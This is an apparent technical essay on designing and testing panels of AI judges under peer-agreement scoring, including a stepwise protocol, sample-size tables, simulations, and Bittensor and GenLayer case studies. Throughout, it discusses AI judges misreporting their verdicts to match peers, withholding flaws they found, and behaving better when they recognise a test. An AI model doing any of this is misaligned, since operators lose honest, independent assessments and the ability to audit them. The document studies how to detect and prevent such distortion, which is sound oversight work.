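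If the final judge couldn't see the earlier forecasts, each judge would shade its own towards the starting belief, as in the table above. But because the final judge can see them, an earlier judge might try to mislead it. Suppose the first judge on the pass-or-fail panel has a fail impression and only one other judge follows. The first judge should expect a final forecast of 27% if it honestly reports 27%, but 69% if it claims 78%, because the second judge will treat the claim as honest. Honesty still scores higher here (0.11 against 0.05), but lying shifts the judge's own benchmark a long way. A single lie has less effect when there are more judges in between, each with fresh evidence.

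Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough judges, they share the same starting beliefs, and their impressions are independent given the truth. If every judge repeats the starting forecast, no judge earns a reward, which makes this uninformative equilibrium less attractive than it is when judges are rewarded for matching. But honesty is a best response only if the other judges are honest. A judge that expects all later judges to drift towards "pass" does better by moving its own report that way before they do.

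Lehmann reviews experiments on earlier markets built on a similar idea, in which traders bet on the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found these markets as accurate as ordinary prediction markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realised that the closing price mattered more than the urn's contents. Slamka and colleagues (2012) tested three versions with 78 people in total, and all three did slightly worse than an ordinary market. On yes-or-no questions, they did no better than chance.

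### When the peers share a mistake

Independence is the assumption that AI judges are most likely to break. On the pass-or-fail panel, each pass impression multiplies the odds that an item is sound by 3.5, so five independent pass impressions bring the odds to 525 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If the five judges are copies of one model that always form the same impression, their evidence is worth only one impression and supports a probability of 78%. A self-resolving market that assumes independence will still close at 99.8% and reward every copy for moving towards that figure. A judge who notices a flaw in the item early and expects the copies to report later will lose points for reporting it.

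The serum's two questions can help if some judges see the flaw and know that others won't. Suppose 30% of a panel fail the neat proof and expect 30% to do so, while the rest pass it and expect only 5% to fail it. The average prediction for "fail" is 12.5%, so the actual 30% is much higher than the panel expected, even though "fail" lost the vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing this "surprisingly popular" answer. Lehmann reports that it was right more often than the majority in their tests. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) replicated those results, but the method did not significantly beat a majority vote in their own new study.

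The method can change the judges' verdict only if at least one judge dissents. A unanimous answer is at least as common as the judges predicted, so it is also the surprisingly popular answer. On the 29 items where Kohli's nine models all chose the same wrong label, asking them to predict one another would not have corrected the label.

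## Testing a panel for distorted reports before relying on it

An operator can measure how far a scoring rule distorts a panel's reports before any decision depends on them. The operator records what each judge reports when nothing is at stake, then changes one thing at a time and counts how often the verdict changes. The most useful items are *conflict items*, where a judge's own verdict goes against what it expects most of its peers to say, because a reward for agreement then favours a dishonest report. The neat but flawed proof is a conflict item, since the grader would fail it but expects 90% of its peers to pass it.

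### The test, step by step

Each request goes in a fresh conversation.

1. Ask for a verdict with no mention of peers, points or consequences. Do this three times per item, and keep the items on which all three of these solo verdicts agree.
2. Ask what share of other judges would pass the item. Comparing this second-order prediction with the solo verdict picks out the conflict items.
3. Ask for a solo verdict a fourth time on the conflict items. Any switches here are noise.
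4. Ask for a verdict under the planned score, in the exact wording that the live panel will see.
5. Offer one point for matching an expert, and in a separate run one point for matching a hidden peer. Keep the rest of the prompt identical.
6. Repeat the offer for matching a peer with four descriptions of the peers: honest graders, graders who answer at random, graders who pass everything, and "models like you".
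7. Drop the points and show the judge four peers' verdicts that all go against its own. Describe these peers as right 55% of the time in one run and 90% in another.

Without step 3, the operator can't tell whether a judge is reacting to the other judges or is inconsistent. Guerra and colleagues used a similar control, having the model they were grading answer each question a second time without seeing any peers.

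The random graders in step 6 also serve as a control for the prompt's mention of peers and points, because a judge that gets one point for any match gains nothing by switching its verdict when its peers flip coins. When the peers pass everything, a judge that calculates its expected points should pass even items that both it and its predicted majority would fail, so the run with those peers should include some of these items.

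It is best to make the descriptions of the other judges true, especially when testing human judges, who may stop believing an operator they catch lying. One short script can serve as a judge that passes every item, and another as a judge that grades by coin flip. People also remember what they have graded, so each condition needs different people or different items.

### How many items it takes

Suppose a judge switches on 5% of conflict items from noise alone, and the operator wants to notice if a reward raises this to 15%. The usual formula for comparing two rates, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

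n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.10, which gives about 140 conflict items per condition. If one item in five qualifies, the operator has to start with about 700 items.

| Switching rate rises from 5% to | Conflict items per condition | Total items, if one in five qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 435 | 2,175 |
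| 15% | 140 | 700 |
| 25% | 49 | 245 |

An AI judge can be given the same items in every condition. Comparing the conditions item by item could then cut the 140 to about 76, if the items that switch because of noise also switch under the reward. If noise affects different items each time, the comparison saves nothing, so it is safer to plan for 140.

Steps 4 to 7 produce nine sets of verdicts to compare with the control. At the 5% level, nine independent comparisons have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by nine lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of conflict items needed to about 235. Choosing one main comparison in advance, such as matching an expert versus matching a hidden peer, and treating the others as exploratory requires fewer items.

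A non-significant result doesn't show that the panel's reports are free of distortion. If 7 of 140 items switch in each condition, the true difference could still be about 5 percentage points in either direction. If a fifth of the items are conflict items, a 10-point rise in switching on them would change only 2% of all reports. That rise still matters because the judge would have dissented in those reports, and the main reason for having more than one judge is that each can catch what the others miss.

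### Noise that looks like strategy

Step 1 uses three solo verdicts because choosing conflict items from a single verdict creates a large false signal. Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 items and gives its usual verdict 95% of the time. Its usual verdict differs from the majority verdict it predicts on 200 items and matches it on the other 800. A single round of verdicts would pick out 190 of the 200 real conflict items, plus 40 items where the judge usually agrees with the predicted majority but happened to answer differently.

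When the operator asks again, the judge switches its verdict on about 10 of the 190 real conflict items and 38 of the 40 accidental ones. It therefore appears to move towards its peers on 21% of conflict items, although nobody has mentioned peers or points. Requiring three matching verdicts removes nearly all of the accidental cases and brings the rate back to 5%. It also discards about one real conflict item in seven, so the operator should start with about 820 items instead of 700.

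The items that fail this filter are worth examining separately because they are the ones on which the judge is uncertain and its peers' reports would give it the most information.

### When the solo verdict isn't what the judge believes

The test assumes that a judge with nothing at stake reports its private judgement. If training has already taught the judge to give the popular verdict, it will also do so in step 1. It would then have few conflict items and rarely switch, so it would look almost perfectly honest.

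The operator can help expose distorted reports by including some items with trusted answers, particularly neat but flawed proofs and untidy but sound ones. The operator can also ask for the same judgement in another form, such as the first step that doesn't follow. A judge that names the flawed step and still passes the proof isn't reporting what it found.

Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that a judge is hiding anything, because the judge may not know which answers are right. This was a likely problem for the judges that Guerra and colleagues tested without an answer key.

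The judge's written reasoning can help here, but whoever reads it should not know which condition it came from. Zhang and Sarkar had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the models' stated beliefs without showing it how the prompt described the opponent or which move the model submitted. A judge that writes "other graders will probably pass this" and then passes the item is likely to be calculating or deferring, but a judge could do either without writing anything of the kind.

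A judge may also recognise the test and behave better during it than in normal use, so test items should look like ordinary ones and be mixed in with them. Better still, the operator can run the main comparison on the live panel by choosing at random, for each item, whether the judge earns its point by matching an expert or a peer. Every live item is then part of the experiment, so there is no separate test to recognise. However, some real verdicts will come from judges with an incentive to misreport, so this method suits low-stakes items.

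### Telling the causes apart

The table gives the pattern to expect if only one cause is at work.

| Condition | Learning | Deference | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for matching a hidden peer | No change | Little change | Switches towards the predicted majority |
| Same points, peers answer at random | No change | Little change | Stops switching |
| Same points, peers pass everything | No change | Little change | Passes everything |
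| No points, visible peers are right 55% of the time | Keeps a confident verdict | Switches anyway | No change |
| No points, visible peers are right 90% of the time | Switches | Switches | No change |
| Remedy | Collect a sealed report first, and don't count later reports as separate evidence | Hide the peers' reports and leave peers out of the prompt | Change what the score rewards, or check enough items against an expert |

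The 55% condition separates learning from deference because such weak evidence shouldn't overturn a confident verdict. Suppose a judge is 80% sure a proof is flawed, and then four independent peers who are each right 55% of the time call it sound. The judge should still be 64% sure it is flawed. If the peers are right 90% of the time, the judge should change its mind.

Real judges will often combine the two behaviors. A judge that learns from visible verdicts may also reason strategically when it can earn points, and it would then need both remedies.

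Some patterns fit none of the three columns. If a judge switches just as often when its peers answer at random, it is probably reacting to the mention of matching without working out what it would gain by matching, and new wording may fix the problem. If no judge switches in any condition but the judges fail the same trusted items, the problem is shared mistakes, and the operator needs different judges.

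Whether the panel is ready depends on the results for the planned score. If a judge changes its report to earn a point from a peer but not under the planned score, the judge is strategic, but the planned score keeps its reports honest.

### Simulating the whole panel

Testing judges one at a time doesn't reveal how they will behave together, so the operator can put the measurements into a simulation. The simulation generates sound and flawed items and uses the judges' measured accuracy and overlap in errors to give each simulated judge an impression of each item. It then assigns each judge a level and an anchor, and calculates the judge's best report. The operator raises the share of judges with a fixed habit until the others stop reporting honestly.

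The next table does this for the first candy payments, using a cognitive hierarchy model in which judges reason 1.5 steps on average. Honest judges pass 20% of flawed items by mistake.

| Level-0 judges | Judges at higher levels | Share of flawed items that an average judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Honest | 20% |
| 80% honest, 20% always pass | Honest | 24% |
| 75% honest, 25% always pass | Always pass | 87% |
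| 50% honest, 25% always pass, 25% always fail | Honest | 23% |

The panel tips when about 21% of its level-0 judges always pass, the same share that tips a single judge. This is because level-1 judges respond only to level-0 peers, and higher-level judges then follow them. Only 22% of this panel is at level 0, so these habitual passers make up just under 5% of all the judges. If the judges averaged 3.7 steps of reasoning, 0.5% would be enough.

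That fragility comes from the model's assumption that judges ignore peers who reason as deeply as they do. The predictions from step 2 can test this assumption. If judges predict their peers' verdicts more accurately than the model implies they should, the simulation should use their predictions in place of the assumption.

Judges on a small fixed panel can switch to passing everything even when the average share of judges who always pass is too low to cause this across the whole pool. Suppose 10% of the judges in a large pool always pass, and the operator draws panels of five. Each judge has four peers, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of them always passes. A judge who knows it has such a peer knows that at least 25% of its peers always pass, and should pass everything. If the operator instead draws a new peer from the whole pool for each item, that share is 10% and the judge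 should stay honest.

A simulation can also make a panel of near copies look safer than it is. If a peer had the same impression as the judge half the time and an independent one otherwise, the tipping share would rise from 21% to 37%.

### Networks that already pay for agreement

Bittensor pays judges for agreement on a large scale. On this network, "miners" supply services such as the output of AI models, and "validators" score them in return for cryptocurrency. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes rules under which validators and their backers received 41% of the rewards, with larger shares for validators whose scores stayed close to the consensus. Anonymous validators could otherwise inflate the scores of miners they own, so Bittensor cuts any score that exceeds what a majority of the stake supports and penalises the validator who gave it.

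Under the same rule, a validator that honestly disagrees with the consensus loses money. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, gives the formulas. A validator divides 100% of its weight among the miners, and each weight counts only up to the consensus for that miner. Suppose a validator thinks three miners deserve 50%, 30% and 20%, while the consensus is 30%, 40% and 30%. If it reports these weights, only 30 + 30 + 20 = 80% of its weight counts, whereas all of it would count if it copied the consensus.

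According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, many large validators skipped the evaluation and submitted the stake-weighted median of other validators' published scores. They earned more per unit of stake than honest validators did, because the median predicts the consensus better than any one validator's own assessment.

To counter copying, Bittensor encrypts the scores and reveals them only after a delay, so a copier sees only old scores. Opentensor simulated this with historical data from 30 subnets, the separate markets that make up the network. The simulated copier held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed its earnings per unit of stake below the median validator's. On the other 10, its earnings per unit of stake stayed at or above the median even with a delay of about a day.

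The penalty for copying was also small. On five of the subnets where sealing worked, the copier still earned about 95% as much as the median validator, without paying for any evaluation. Copying would remain better than backing another validator until the copier's relative earnings fell to 82%, which didn't happen on any subnet. Delays beyond about six hours usually added little, and they slowed the discovery of good new miners.

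Sealing scores prevents copying only if the right scores keep changing. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying when miners' rankings are static, because old scores remain accurate. Opentensor also suggested occasional tests with known answers, with penalties large enough to make up for how rarely the tests occur, but left the idea for future work.

Each essay or proof a grading panel judges is new, so a judge can't learn its peers' current verdicts from last week's reports. It can still learn how lenient each peer is and use that to match them, so the operator should keep old reports sealed too.

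GenLayer, a network that settles questions by a vote among validators running different AI models, is closer to the panels considered here. A lead validator proposes a result, the others work independently, and they submit encrypted votes before anyone reveals one. In January 2026, GenLayer was finalising a system of rewards and penalties based on whether each validator votes with the majority. *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution* documents a simulator for such a system, which pays a fee to validators in the majority and penalises those in the minority "for being incorrect".

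Under those rules, a validator should vote for whichever side it thinks is more likely to win. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because it applies equally to both votes. Anyone can appeal to a larger group of new validators, and in the simulator a successful appeal penalises the original majority. This gives validators a reason to consider how a second panel would vote, which helps only if that panel makes different mistakes. If models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If they all make the same mistakes, a panel of either size is right 70% of the time.

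### Running the panel

Every judge should submit a sealed report before it sees any other judge's. If the judges then discuss the item, the operator can collect a second report but should keep the first. The operator should use the first reports to count independent votes, measure overlap in errors and notice when judges start to drift. The second reports may be more accurate, but they don't count as separate votes.

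The scoring design includes what judges are told about their peers and their rewards. The live prompt should use the same wording as the test, since even a synonym can change a model's predictions. It shouldn't mention how lenient the other judges are or hint that the operator values consensus. If describing the peers as honest reduces switching in step 6, and the test shows that they are mostly honest, the operator might as well say so.

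Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make them independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models from six families for shared failures. It uses the other models' results to estimate how hard each question is, then calculates how often two models should fail together if their errors are otherwise unrelated. If each has a 10% chance of getting an easy question wrong, both should fail only 1% of the time. The paper's index adds up the shared failures beyond the expected rate and gives more weight to easy questions, where failing together is more suspicious.

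Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence between models. Judges that shared more failures tended to approve too many wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5 on one set of questions and 0.45 on another. Something else about the models could explain part of this correlation. They then gave each judge a weight that rose with its accuracy and fell with its overlap with the other judges and with the model it was grading. This weighted vote was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority. An operator with a few hundred trusted items could do the same, and could avoid judges that fail on the same items as the model they grade.

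Removing judges who often disagree with the panel can remove its most accurate member. Suppose four judges are right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while a fifth is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. On pass-or-fail items, the fifth agrees with the others only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, while the other four always agree with one another. A rule that drops judges with less than 65% agreement would therefore remove the fifth. It would also bring back rewards for agreement, since a judge would have to predict its peers' answers to stay on the panel. Disagreement is a good reason to send an item to an expert, but the decision to drop a judge should depend on its accuracy on items the expert has answered.
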